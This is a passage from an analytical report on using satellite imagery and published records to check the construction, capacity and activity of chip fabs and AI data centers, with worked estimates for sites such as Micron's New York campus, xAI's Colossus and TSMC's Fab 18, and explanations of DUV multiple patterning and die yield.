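The stages overlap, so an image rarely corresponds to one month in a plan. The department's main review gives roughly one year per fab for exterior construction, but Appendix N lists 22 months from the first foundations to the end of building erection. Interior work may explain part of the gap, since crews would install pipes and wiring on each floor as soon as they had enclosed it. An analyst who relied on the one-year figure could wrongly conclude that a normal project was running late.

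The best time to buy a sharp image is in the weeks before the roof hides the floor. The Federation of American Scientists points out that a data center's foundations can show where the rows of computers will go. A fab's floor may similarly show where the cleanroom will be, because many cleanrooms stand on thick concrete with a regular pattern of holes that lets air flow downwards. If the archives contain a sharp image of that floor, it will give a better estimate of the cleanroom's area than an image of the finished roof.

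### Where visible progress stops

In Micron's draft schedule, crews would finish the first fab's building in the second quarter of 2028 and could start moving in production equipment the same quarter. Operations would begin three quarters later. The fourth fab would open in 2041, but the campus would not reach full production until 2045. Satellite images would show little change during most of this period.

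Three kinds of work take place under the closed roof. During fit-out, crews build the cleanroom's walls and filtered ceiling and connect it to the gas, water and exhaust systems. Next they install the production machines, which the industry calls tools. Engineers then run test wafers until the machines meet their specifications, a step called qualification. The U.S. Department of Commerce expects a significant part of the 16 years of construction in New York to happen inside the building shells, with only equipment deliveries visible to the public.

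Equipment deliveries are hard to use as evidence. A NIST review of Intel's site in Arizona estimates 2,700 pieces of equipment each for two fabs, Fab 52 and Fab 62, with an average of 18 delivery trucks a day and about 1,950 extra workers. If the trucks arrived over 12 hours and each stayed for two, a daytime image would show about three of them. The machines would be in crates, so the trucks would look like any others. The extra workers' cars might be noticeable at an isolated fab, but at a site like Micron's, builders would be arriving for the next fab at the same time. Micron expects up to 4,200 construction workers a day at the peaks.

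A finished shell can also stand empty. The tools in an advanced fab generally cost more than the building, so a company has good reason to build the shell early and wait to buy them. It may lose a customer, run short of money or fail to get an export licence for key machines. The completed roof would look the same in photographs in each case, and the company may be happy to let people assume that production is close.

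Outdoor utilities are only partial evidence of whether a plant is making chips. If an analyst can rule out shared or hidden supplies, a shell with no gas supply, cooling equipment or exhaust system cannot be making chips in any quantity. But a complete set of utilities doesn't prove that the tools have arrived, because the company may have installed everything outside and then stopped.

The delay to Micron's New York project emerged before the building had a shell. Construction Dive, a trade news site, reports that the final environmental review moved the opening of the first fab from 2028 to 2030. Micron attributed the change to the industry's experience of building fabs on new sites in the United States. Satellites could not have revealed the delay at the time, because it affected work that was still years away. A half-finished building in 2028 would be badly late by the original schedule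 but could be on time by the revised one, so an analyst needs to record which schedule they are comparing the images with.

Important changes can continue inside a fab long after it opens. Micron expects to keep around 300 construction workers at its finished campus to install each new generation of memory technology. NIST's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) and the CHIPS Act* describes a separate federal review, completed in 2024, for subsidised projects that modernise or expand fabs within their existing footprints. Such projects, like TSMC's move of some 5 nm capacity to 3 nm, may not change how the plant looks from above.

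### Testing company announcements

Companies announce construction milestones to reassure investors, customers and governments, and analysts can check some of these claims against images. For example, the free images confirmed the groundbreaking of the Ajman data center. Its developer, Khazna, said in October 2024 that the site would have 20 halls of 5 MW each, cover 100,000 square metres and be operational by the third quarter of 2025. On 21 April 2025, Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete.

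The Federation of American Scientists compared this claim with images from before and after the announcement. On 3 April the foundations were still incomplete, with large stretches of bare ground to the east. Images from 28 May and 10 June show pale material, probably concrete slabs, being laid over a dark base layer. By 22 August thin metal supports stood on much of the foundation, but the easternmost part was still exposed. The roof had progressed significantly by 13 November.

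The report treats the 3 April image as proof that the steel could not have been finished, but the August image is better evidence. The April image was taken 18 days before the announcement, so someone defending Khazna could argue that a crew finished the steel in that time. In August, four months after the supposed completion, part of the building still had no visible steel. The only remaining defence is that "steel structures" might refer to something other than the building's frame, which the report acknowledges. A claim that a steel frame covers the whole foundation would leave much less room for dispute.

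The same April announcement gave December 2026 as the completion date for an "initial project phase". This was more realistic than the original 15-month plan, since most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. Khazna therefore overstated its progress and corrected its schedule in the same press release, which is a reason to test each claim separately. The method should also work well for the early stages of fab construction, because the planned Ajman site is about the size of one of Micron's New York fab buildings.

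A Chinese brokerage applied a similar comparison to fabs in 2026, using images from the Jilin-1 satellite constellation. The Chinese financial news site 中财网 summarized the findings in *卫星遥感确认半导体资本开支加速 洁净室板块迎建设高峰* (2026), whose title translates in part as "Satellite remote sensing confirms accelerating semiconductor capital spending." The brokerage found that work on Micron's main building in Idaho was advancing steadily, that the first concrete had been poured at its New York project, and that its sites in Singapore and Japan were expanding. It judged these findings broadly consistent with Micron's disclosures. At TSMC's Arizona site, it saw some buildings reaching their full height while groundwork continued elsewhere.

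These findings are plausible, and it is useful that a Chinese firm using Chinese images broadly agreed with an American company's account of its own progress. But the article omits the image dates, resolutions, measured areas and the brokerage's name, so other analysts would struggle to repeat the work. "Broadly consistent" is also an easy standard to meet if nobody specifies in advance what would count as a discrepancy. Images of construction cannot confirm the article's statements that TSMC's first Arizona fab is already in volume production and that the second should begin making 3 nm chips in 2027.

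The brokerage also concluded that fabs outside China were moving from structural work to cleanrooms and building systems, and it named three listed cleanroom contractors that might benefit. A closed roof makes it reasonable to infer the shift to cleanrooms, but the images do not show cleanroom work, and a brokerage has an interest in giving clients a reason to buy shares.

The New York result is also very weak evidence of when the fab will open. The original draft schedule had foundation work starting in August 2026, the month of the article, so the first concrete was on time, but by then the expected opening had already slipped to 2030.

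## Estimating activity and capacity from the outside

Once builders finish the outdoor work at a plant, a verifier has to estimate how much the plant can produce and whether it is running. Analysts have mostly done this for AI data centers. A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, which usually leaves through equipment that a satellite can photograph. A fab also gives off a lot of heat, but it is much harder to estimate what the plant produces from that heat.

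### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a series of estimates that starts with a sharp image and ends with a number of chips. The analyst decides what type of cooling the site uses, then counts the units and the fans on each one. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, for example, the image shows rows of boxes with 24 fans each, which Epoch AI identifies as air-cooled chillers. Epoch AI then estimates how much heat each unit can remove, using a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Three formulas do the rest:

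   IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

   Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

   Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server and IT overhead)

The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than the computers, such as lighting and power supplies. PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power, which is the electricity that the computers use. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators, unless it has better evidence. A final overhead covers everything in the servers and network besides the AI chips, and is about 1.74 for recent Nvidia systems.

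Suppose an image shows 100 chillers that can each remove 1.7 MW of heat. With a cooling overhead of 1.1, the IT power is about 155 MW, and with a peak PUE of 1.4 the whole site could draw 216 MW. The site has room for about 74,000 chips if each uses 1.2 kW, or about 127,000 if they are older chips that use 0.7 kW. The image doesn't show which chips are inside, so Epoch AI infers the type from what the owner was buying about a quarter before the building opened.

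Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be half or double the model's figure, and TechSpot reports that much of this depends on fan speed. In practice, Epoch AI's estimates have been closer, at 77% to 118% of the comparison value where it had one. But Epoch AI mentions in a footnote that the largest error was once higher and that it tuned the model partly on the same reference data, so this range probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. Epoch AI also estimates in the footnote that 80% of the IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That margin is a safer guide for a new site, and applying it to the 74,000 chips above would give a range of 53,000 to 104,000.

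The best match is at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5 m fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW. However, this tests only the estimate of cooling capacity, not the conversion from cooling capacity to IT power. Dividing 210.5 MW by an overhead of 1.1 gives about 190 MW, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 79 MW of IT power for each building on the site. Spare towers may explain some of the gap. An analyst who had only the image would have estimated more than twice the listed IT power.

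Misidentifying the equipment can cause even larger errors. Epoch AI once applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. The model doesn't cover standard Amazon data centers because they have no obvious external fans, although a single one can house tens of thousands of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

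Epoch AI therefore checks the cooling estimate against other evidence where it can. It had six estimates of total power for each building at Abilene, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

### What the Colossus sites show

The Federation of American Scientists describes a check of Epoch AI's capacity estimate for Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis. Epoch AI calculated roughly 200 to 500 MW from the cooling equipment, and the published expected capacity was 300 MW. The published figure is within the estimated range, but the range is wide enough to fit any capacity across a 2.5-fold span.

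The report also estimated power from the size of a substation. In July 2024 the local utility labelled two substations on a satellite image, an existing one of 8 MW and a planned one of 150 MW. A third later appeared that was about as large as the planned one, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. The utility's announcement of May 2025 supports this. It said xAI was receiving 150 MW (8 MW from the old substation and 142 MW from the new one) and had asked for another 150 MW, for which a further substation was under construction. The image showed only that the substations were similar in size, so the estimate in megawatts depended on the utility's figure.

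The 300 MW used to check the cooling estimate appears to be the total of these grid supplies. It is a poor measure of what the site could use, because xAI also had gas turbines there. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* now lists 340 MW for the computers alone, based partly on disclosed chip numbers. Anthropic, which rents the site, cited more than 300 MW in May 2026. At a peak PUE of 1.4, 340 MW of IT power would mean 476 MW for the whole facility. The original range of 200 to 500 MW includes both 300 MW and 476 MW, so it was too wide to distinguish between them.

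Timing adds to the uncertainty. In September 2025 the third substation looked complete but did not appear connected to the building. Workers were also replacing chillers with cooling towers, and Epoch AI cut its estimate of IT power from 340 to 268 MW. It restored the higher figure in November, apparently because the utility had expected to connect the substation that autumn. The first image Epoch AI describes as showing the cables in place is from February 2026.

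Colossus 2, a larger site nearby, allows a more precise comparison. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* counted 119 chillers on 22 August 2025, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* counted 121 on 8 September. Both put the capacity at about 200 MW. A company filing describes a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors, which Epoch AI converts to 239 MW of IT power. The estimate from the chillers was therefore about 16% too low. Dividing 200 MW by the same power per processor gives 92,000 processors, which is a good estimate for a method based on counting chillers, but the calculation requires knowing the type of processor.

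Counting cooling units is particularly useful for testing exaggerated claims. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* disputed a claim of 1 GW because satellite images suggested the site had only 350 MW of cooling. Even if that estimate was too low by half, the site could not have run 1 GW of computers. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), Epoch AI had expected the site to reach 1 GW of total facility power in February 2026. In April, it put the site's IT power at 490 MW. By June 2026, the cooling estimate had risen to about 850 MW.

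According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing power, argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are difficult to determine from satellite images. The Federation replies that analysts can still use the images to verify construction independently and make broad estimates of capacity.

Heim and Pilz are right that satellite images don't reveal the type of chip, which Epoch AI gets from other sources. They are also right that the images don't reveal power consumption, since nobody can see how fast the fans are turning, and a half-empty data center has the same cooling towers as a full one. The number of chips is hard to estimate for both reasons. But a rough upper limit on capacity was enough to test the 1 GW claim, and many claims about data centers are that coarse. Verifying an agreement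 that capped chip numbers to within 10% would require much better evidence.

### Why the method is weaker for fabs

An analyst could try the same approach on a fab by counting cooling towers, estimating the plant's power use and converting that into wafer output. The first step is harder than at a data center because many fabs keep their chillers indoors, as Micron plans to do in New York. The cooling towers might still distinguish a very large plant from a small one. SEMI's *Being "Idle" to Make Money* puts the power demand of a large fab at about 100 MW, similar to that of a sizeable data center.

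The next problem is working out how much of that power goes to production. With a peak PUE between 1.2 and 1.4, the computers in a data center take 71% to 83% of its power. Published figures for fabs vary far more:

| Source | Share of a fab's energy |
| --- | --- |
| Semiconductor Digest's *Semiconductor Plants Show Dramatic Energy Reduction, Says Report* | Process equipment: more than 50% |
| Schneider Electric's *Making Semiconductor Production More Energy Efficient* (2017) | Cleanroom heating, ventilation and air conditioning: about 50%; wafer processing tools: 30% to 40% |
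| SEMI | Tools, vacuum pumps and exhaust treatment together: the "vast majority" of electricity |

Some of the disagreement is probably about definitions, such as whether the vacuum pumps below the cleanroom count as part of the tools or part of the building. Intel's *Energy Conservation Case Study* (2020) notes that tools also drive energy use indirectly, because other systems have to remove their heat and clean their exhaust. On these figures, the tools in a 100 MW fab could be using 30 MW or well over 50 MW.

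Even an exact figure for the tools' power use would not give the number of wafers. A data center analyst can look up the power of an Nvidia chip, but there is no equivalent figure for a wafer. Chen notes in *Energy Efficiency Standards Initiative* that the power needed per unit of wafer area varies with the technology and process complexity. A benchmarking study by EPRI, an American electricity research institute, found that depositing thin films, etching, heating wafers and printing patterns all use significant electricity. Advanced chips go through many more of these steps than older ones, and a single extreme ultraviolet lithography machine draws roughly a megawatt. Memory and processor fabs also need different mixes of tools.

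A plant that draws 100 MW continuously uses about 73,000 MWh a month. That is enough for 73,000 wafers if each takes 1 MWh, but only about 24,000 if each takes 3 MWh. Both energy figures per wafer are illustrative. An analyst needs to know the process node to choose between them, but the node is in doubt in the hypothetical 28 nm declaration.

Old benchmarks are also risky. Semiconductor Digest reports that between 1997 and 2011 the energy efficiency of process equipment improved by half, while the energy used by other equipment fell to a quarter of its 1997 level, so a conversion factor from the 1990s would have been badly wrong by 2011. *A comparative study on energy performance assessment for HVAC systems* lists several earlier benchmarks, including one of 14 fabs from 1997 and one of nine fabs from 1999. These covered plants for 150 mm and 200 mm wafers, which are smaller than those used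 in advanced fabs.

A fab's power use also does not fall in proportion to its output, because the cleanroom's air handling keeps running. Operators tend to leave pumps and tools on as well, since restarting them takes time and can contaminate the equipment. Schneider Electric says much of the equipment is larger than necessary and runs above its specification, to the point where chillers cool the water more than the air conditioning needs.

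The industry's efforts to save energy are indirect evidence that a fab's power use does not follow its production, since they would be unnecessary if it did. SEMI's article argues for powering equipment down when it has no work. Semiconductor Engineering's *Saving Energy In The Fab* describes a standard, SEMI E167, under which the fab's control system sends each tool its expected waiting time so that the tool can enter "a true 'idle mode'". Semiconductor Digest reports that an industry research group also advised its members on idle modes for vacuum pumps and on reducing cleanroom airflow. As more fabs adopt these measures, power should become a better sign of output, but the relationship will differ from plant to plant.

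If 70% of a fab's power load is fixed and 30% is proportional to production, halving output reduces power use by only 15%. An estimate of power use that could be wrong by a factor of 1.4 would not reveal that change.

### Estimating wafers from floor area

Floor area is easier to measure than power, so it is a more natural starting point for a fab:

   Wafer starts per month = footprint × cleanroom levels × usable share × wafer starts per square metre

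The usable share is the fraction of each level that is cleanroom rather than corridors, offices and service areas. The last factor is the number of wafers per month that one square metre of cleanroom can support.

TSMC's Fab 18 in Tainan is a useful test because the company published its planned capacity. When construction began in January 2018, TSMC said the first three phases would process more than a million 300 mm wafers a year, or about 83,000 a month. It gave a total floor area of 950,000 square metres, including more than 160,000 square metres of cleanroom. The footprint in the table is the total floor area divided by five or six storeys. An analyst with a sharp image could measure the footprint to within a few percent.

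| Factor | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Footprint (sq m) | 160,000 | 190,000 |
| Cleanroom levels | 1 | 2 |
| Usable share | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Monthly wafer starts per sq m of cleanroom | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| **Wafer starts per month** | **25,600** | **228,000** |

The usable share is centred on the 50% in Micron's plans. The upper value in the fourth row is based on an older TSMC plant, Fab 15 in Taichung. TSMC planned to make over 100,000 wafers a month there, initially at 40 and 28 nm, in about 104,000 square metres of cleanroom, or roughly one wafer per square metre per month. The lower value is based on a guess that an advanced process needs two and a half times as much room.

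The published figure of 83,000 is within the range, but so is almost any other plausible figure, because the high estimate is nine times the low one. Better images would help only a little, since the high estimate would still be seven and a half times the low one even if the footprint were known exactly.

Knowing the cleanroom area would help much more. Multiplying the published 160,000 square metres by the values in the fourth row gives 64,000 to 160,000 wafers a month, a range of only two and a half to one, so it is worth looking for a permit or an image from before the roof went on. The published area also suggests that the number of levels matters, because with a single level even the high values in the table would give only 114,000 square metres of cleanroom.

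The density at Fab 18 works out at about 0.52 wafers per square metre, a little over half that of Fab 15. Most of the difference probably comes from the process, since TSMC designed Fab 18 for 5 nm chips. (Both capacities are plans, and neither says how many wafers the plants processed in a given month.)

This difference could help test the invented declaration of 20,000 wafers a month at 28 nm. At Fab 15's density, the plant would need about 20,000 square metres of cleanroom. Suppose an image taken during construction shows 40,000. The company may have left half of it empty for later expansion, which is common, or it may plan to make 20,000 wafers a month at 5 nm, which would need about that much space. The mismatch would give inspectors a specific question to ask about the extra space, though it would not prove that the declaration was false.

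### Signs that a plant is running

Both methods estimate a plant's capacity. An analyst has to judge separately whether it is operating, and the hardest case is an idling fab. Its cleanroom is on and its tools are ready, but it is processing few or no wafers. The table shows how such a plant would probably look, inferred from how fabs work.

| Sign | Fab in full production | Fab that is idling | What else could explain a change |
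| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heat from roof and cooling equipment | Warm day and night | Slightly cooler | Weather, season, insulation |
| Vapour plumes from cooling towers | Visible in cool, damp air | Smaller, or the same | Humidity, wind, plume-reducing towers |
| Parked cars | Full at every shift | Somewhat fewer at first, far fewer after layoffs | Holidays, company buses, construction workers |
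| Deliveries | Regular chemical trucks | Fewer chemical trucks | Time of day, pipelines, large storage tanks |
| Night lights | Lit roads and yards | Almost the same | Neighbouring plants, security rules |

Heat is the most promising sign, especially at night. In January 2026 SatVu released a thermal image of a large cryptocurrency-mining site in Rockdale, Texas. Lagonsin (2026), in *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*, reports the company's claim that heat from chillers, transformers and electrical yards shows which parts of the site are running. The claim is plausible, but the article includes no operating records to check it against. SatVu also promoted the image as near-real-time, although Payload notes that it came from HotSat-1, so it was at least two years old.

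A cryptocurrency mine is also about the easiest case for thermal imaging, because it consists almost entirely of computers that turn electricity into heat, and a section that is switched off soon cools down. In an idling fab, the air conditioning, pumps and many of the tools would still be warm. Thermal images should therefore be much better at detecting a complete fab shutdown, in which even the cleanroom is off, than at detecting a fall in production.

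The other signs are weaker. The Federation of American Scientists does not consider vehicles significant evidence of activity at a data center, because they show only that staff are probably on site. Fabs employ many more people, so a car park that empties over several months would be evidence of falling activity, but it may stay full through a long slump if the company keeps its skilled engineers. A month's wafers can fit in one truck, so nearly all the trucks an analyst sees will be bringing supplies or removing waste. Analysts can learn little about individual buildings from night lights, because the free night-time satellite images have pixels about 750 m wide and cleanrooms rarely have windows.

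Combining these signs helps less than it seems to, because a working cleanroom can produce nearly all of them even when the fab is idle. Suppose 95% of producing fabs and 90% of idling ones have warm cooling towers. An analyst who initially thought production and idling equally likely would be only 51% confident of production after seeing the heat. Five equally strong signs would raise that to about 57% if they were independent, but they aren't.

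Even at data centers, analysts often judge whether a building is operating by how far construction has progressed. Epoch AI treated the first Google building in Omaha as operational because its roof had been complete for six months and its outdoor equipment had looked finished for five. Epoch AI sometimes also uses thermal images from drones, which fly much closer than satellites. A rule based on elapsed time would be risky for a fab, since a finished shell can stand for years without tools.

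SatVu's example and Epoch AI's error figures both come from sites full of computers, so neither shows how accurate these methods would be at a fab. A fair test would compare images of a fab with its production records during a slump. HotSat-1's archive may already allow such a test, because the satellite was working for about half of 2023, the year Micron cut its wafer starts by nearly 30%. If the archive includes night images of Micron's fabs, analysts could look for the cut. It might be hard to detect, because with 70% of the load fixed, a 30% cut in wafers would reduce a plant's power use by only 9%.

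## Production steps that cannot be seen from outside the cleanroom

Even if thermal images could reveal that a fab had cut production, they would not show which chips it was still making. That depends on what the machines in the cleanroom do to each wafer. A chip has dozens of patterned layers, most of them made with the same few types of machine. A 7 nm chip needs many more passes through these machines than a 28 nm chip, but the extra passes use much the same gases, water and power.

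### Building one layer of a chip

The cycle usually begins with deposition, in which a machine coats the wafer with a thin film of insulator, metal or another material. Most films in a 28 nm chip are thick enough to grow in a continuous flow of gas. A 7 nm chip needs more films that are only a few nanometres thick and that cover vertical surfaces evenly. McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, describes machines that add such films one atomic layer at a time. (McGuire helped develop US controls on chipmaking equipment, and the document is his testimony to Congress.)

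Lithography transfers the circuit pattern to the wafer. A machine spreads a light-sensitive coating called resist over the film, a scanner projects the pattern onto the resist through a mask, and a developer washes away the exposed parts. At 28 nm, deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners can print nearly every layer in one exposure. At 7 nm, the finest layers need either several DUV exposures or one extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) exposure.

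Etching then removes the film wherever the resist is gone, usually with ionised gas. The transistors in a 28 nm chip are flat, while those in a 7 nm chip have thin upright fins, so the etching machine has to cut narrower and deeper trenches for the 7 nm chip. For some layers, an implantation machine fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how well it conducts. Fins need shallow doses at carefully chosen angles, but the machines are broadly similar for both kinds of chip.

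Cleaning removes residue after most of these steps, so a 7 nm wafer needs many more cleans. Polishing grinds the surface flat with a slurry so the next pattern will be in focus. Measuring machines check the thickness of the films, the width of the lines and the alignment of the layers. 7 nm chips need more of these checks because a pattern a few nanometres out of place can ruin the chip.

Some of this work has effects outside the cleanroom, but none of them points clearly to a node:

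| Step | What enters or leaves the building | Why it does not reveal the node |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deposition | Process gases, exhaust for the scrubbers | Both nodes use many of the same gases |
| Lithography | Solvent vapour from the resist, heat | Both nodes need solvent treatment and cooling |
| Etching | Acidic and fluorinated exhaust | It goes to the same kinds of scrubber |
| Implantation | Very little, since the gases come in small cylinders | A few more cylinders are invisible among other deliveries |
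| Cleaning | Large flows of pure water and wastewater | The flow also rises with the number of wafers |
| Polishing | Wastewater containing slurry | Treatment is often indoors and similar at both nodes |
| Measurement | Almost nothing except heat | There is nothing distinctive to see |

Wafers that need more steps use more water and gas but, as with power, an analyst would have to know the number of wafers to work out the steps per wafer. Suppose a 28 nm wafer needs 40 lithography passes and a 7 nm wafer needs 80 with DUV scanners (round numbers, for illustration). A fab that can carry out 800,000 passes a month could process 20,000 wafers at 28 nm or 10,000 at 7 nm. Its scrubbers and water treatment would be about equally busy either way, because their load mostly follows the total number of steps. An analyst therefore couldn't tell which wafers the fab was making even from a perfect measurement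 of its water use.

### How DUV scanners make 7 nm chips

The finest pattern that a scanner can print in one exposure depends on its light and its lens:

   Smallest pitch = 2 × k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The pitch is the distance from one line to the next. The smallest pitch that one exposure can print is 2k times the wavelength of the light, divided by the lens's numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k depends on the resist, the mask and other details of the process. It cannot go below 0.25, and about 0.28 is a practical limit. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners have a wavelength of 193 nm and a numerical aperture of 1.35, so their smallest pitch is 80 nm. One exposure is therefore enough for the finest wiring in a typical 28 nm chip, which has a pitch of about 90 nm. In a 7 nm chip, the pitch is about 40 nm for the wiring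 and 30 nm for the fins, so one DUV exposure cannot print either.

Multiple patterning gets around this limit. In one version, engineers split a pattern with a 40 nm pitch between two masks, each with an 80 nm pitch. They print and etch the first set of lines, then print and etch the second set in the gaps. The two sets have to line up almost perfectly, or some lines will touch.

A second version avoids most of the alignment problem. The scanner prints temporary lines at a pitch of 80 nm, and a deposition machine covers them with a film. An etching machine removes the film from the flat surfaces, leaving it only on the sides of the lines. Removing the temporary lines then leaves two thin walls for each line, at a pitch of 40 nm. Repeating the process on those walls reduces the pitch to 20 nm, which is more than fine enough for the fins. Only the original lines, and the cuts that later trim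 the pattern, require a scanner. The other steps use deposition, etching and cleaning machines, which are all types of machine that a 28 nm fab already has.

The extra steps take time and spoil chips. If each pass ruined 1% of the chips, 40 passes would leave 67% working and 80 passes only 45%. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) notes that Chinese engineers accept the higher costs and lower yields of repeated exposures to make Huawei's Ascend AI chips. According to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, industry insiders put the yield of this approach at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. Electronics360, a trade site, also reports worsening yields as SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, moves to quadruple patterning.

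SMIC started using DUV scanners for 7 nm production without announcing it. SemiAnalysis' *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs*, from July 2022, describes a small cryptocurrency-mining chip that SMIC made without EUV. The chip's designer said production had begun in July 2021. Outsiders learned of the process a year later, when TechInsights bought one of the chips and took it apart. Taipei Times (2022) reported that an unnamed person familiar with the matter confirmed the finding. SMIC later made 7 nm processors for a Huawei smartphone, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*.

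SemiAnalysis judged that almost all the equipment for SMIC's 14 nm process would also work for its 7 nm process. A 28 nm plant equipped only for flat transistors would lack some of the machines needed to make the fins used in 14 nm and 7 nm chips. But Tom's Hardware's *China's Largest Chipmaker Delays New Fab, Sanctions Likely Root Cause* points out that machines for 14 nm chips can also make 28 nm chips, in most cases more productively. A company therefore has an innocent reason to install 14 nm machines in a plant it has declared as 28 nm, and the plant would then have most of the equipment it needs for 7 nm.

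Chinese companies have plenty of the necessary scanners. McGuire says they bought 90 of ASML's most capable type of DUV machine in 2024, about 70% of ASML's sales of that type, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese fabs have at least 340 DUV machines.

The US government has already had to deal with a plant much like the one in the invented declaration. In April 2026 the Department of Commerce told several equipment makers to stop certain shipments to two facilities of Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. Newsmax's *US Halts Chip Tool Shipments to China's Hua Hong* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, identifies one as Fab 6 in Shanghai. Huali, Hua Hong's contract-manufacturing business, lists the plant's technology as 28/22 nm on its website. Unnamed sources told Reuters that Huali had been developing a 7 nm process there since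 2025. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China No.2 Foundry* (2026) reports a target of several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026.

TrendForce relies on the same Reuters report, so it does not independently confirm the account. Hua Hong did not immediately respond to the report. The website may be accurate, since a plant can sell 28 nm chips while its engineers prepare a 7 nm line in one part of the cleanroom. For a verifier, it matters that the evidence came from people who knew about the plans.

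McGuire makes a similar allegation about new SMIC fabs in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin. He says they are publicly described as 28 nm projects but that "evidence suggests" work well below 28 nm. He doesn't say what the evidence is, so the claim is little more than a reason to investigate those sites.

### Looking for traces of EUV

EUV scanners use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. With a numerical aperture of 0.33 and a comfortable k of 0.4, the formula gives a pitch of about 33 nm, so one exposure can replace several DUV ones. McGuire compares the size of an EUV scanner's vacuum chamber to a bus and says that shipping one machine takes three Boeing 747s. There are three plausible ways a machine that large could leave a trace outside.

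Analysts cannot reliably tell from a fab's height whether it uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. An EUV scanner needs an overhead crane for maintenance and space for a powerful laser, usually on the floor below. If this added 3 m to the building, the shadow would be 5.2 m longer with the sun 30 degrees above the horizon, or about ten pixels in a 50 cm image. An analyst could measure a difference of that size, but would not know how tall the building would have been without EUV. Fab heights vary by much more than 3 m for other reasons, such as the number of cleanroom levels and the size of the air-handling equipment.

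It is harder to tell from a plant's power use whether it runs EUV scanners. If a 5 nm-class wafer needs 14 EUV exposures and one scanner can make 60,000 exposures a month, a plant that starts 20,000 wafers a month needs five scanners. At roughly a megawatt each, they would draw about 5 MW. In a 100 MW fab, that is far smaller than the error in any estimate of power use based on cooling equipment. The net increase is smaller still, because the scanners replace some DUV exposures and etching that would also have used power.

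Of the three, hydrogen is the most specific to EUV lithography, because EUV scanners need a steady flow of it to keep tin from the light source off the mirrors. A plant with several scanners may therefore have extra hydrogen storage and equipment to burn off the used gas. But fabs also use hydrogen for heating wafers and growing silicon films, and from above a hydrogen tank looks much like a tank of another gas. The hydrogen may also arrive by pipeline. An inspector who could read the labels and meters in the gas yard would learn much more about it than an analyst with a 30 cm image.

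These traces would justify at most a low-confidence guess that a plant uses EUV, and even a correct guess would not prove that it made AI processors, because memory makers use EUV too. A plant without EUV could still make advanced chips, since SMIC reached 7 nm even though the Dutch government has blocked EUV sales to China since 2019. An EUV scanner would matter more as a sign of future advances. David Dai of the broker Bernstein, quoted in Hindustan Times, thinks Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their chips further with their current tools. ASML's records would be far better evidence of a scanner than an image, since no other company sells the machines.

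### From wafers to AI chips

The earlier estimate for the invented plant assumed that all of its 20,000 monthly wafers carried AI processors. Suppose a verifier knows that the plant has switched to 7 nm and still starts that many wafers, but not how many of them are for AI. The usual approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is:

   Dies per wafer = π × (d ÷ 2)² ÷ S − π × d ÷ √(2 × S)

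Here d is the diameter of the wafer and S is the area of the die. For a 300 mm wafer and an 800 sq mm die, the first term is 88.4, the wafer's area divided by the die's. The second term subtracts 23.6 for the incomplete dies around the edge. The result is 64.8, so the wafer holds about 64 complete dies. The earlier estimate of 65 rounded this up. Multiplying by 20,000 wafers gives 1.28 million dies a month, before allowing for defects or wafers that carry other products.

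   Good AI dies per month = 1,280,000 × AI share × yield

The AI share is the fraction of wafers that carry AI processors.

| AI share of wafers | Yield 30% | Yield 50% | Yield 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 38,400 | 64,000 | 89,600 |
| 30% | 115,200 | 192,000 | 268,800 |
| 50% | 192,000 | 320,000 | 448,000 |

The highest figure is almost 12 times the lowest, and no satellite image would narrow that range. The number of wafers is also uncertain. If it had a ninefold range, like the floor-area estimate for TSMC's Fab 18, the highest figure would be about 100 times the lowest.

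The AI share accounts for a factor of five and the yield for a factor of 2.3, so a verifier who could get only one more fact should ask about the customers' orders. The share can also change quickly, because a company could switch a line from phone processors to AI processors at the same node by changing the masks, without new machines.

The yield of one product is difficult to infer from that of another because yield depends on die size. In a simple model where defects fall at random, the yield is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and A is the die area in square centimetres. A yield of 30% on an 800 sq mm die corresponds to 0.15 defects per square centimetre. SMIC's cryptocurrency chip measured only 19.3 sq mm, so at the same defect rate about 97% of those chips would have worked. This may help explain why SMIC made such a small chip first. A high yield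 on a small chip is therefore poor evidence that the plant can make large AI processors economically.

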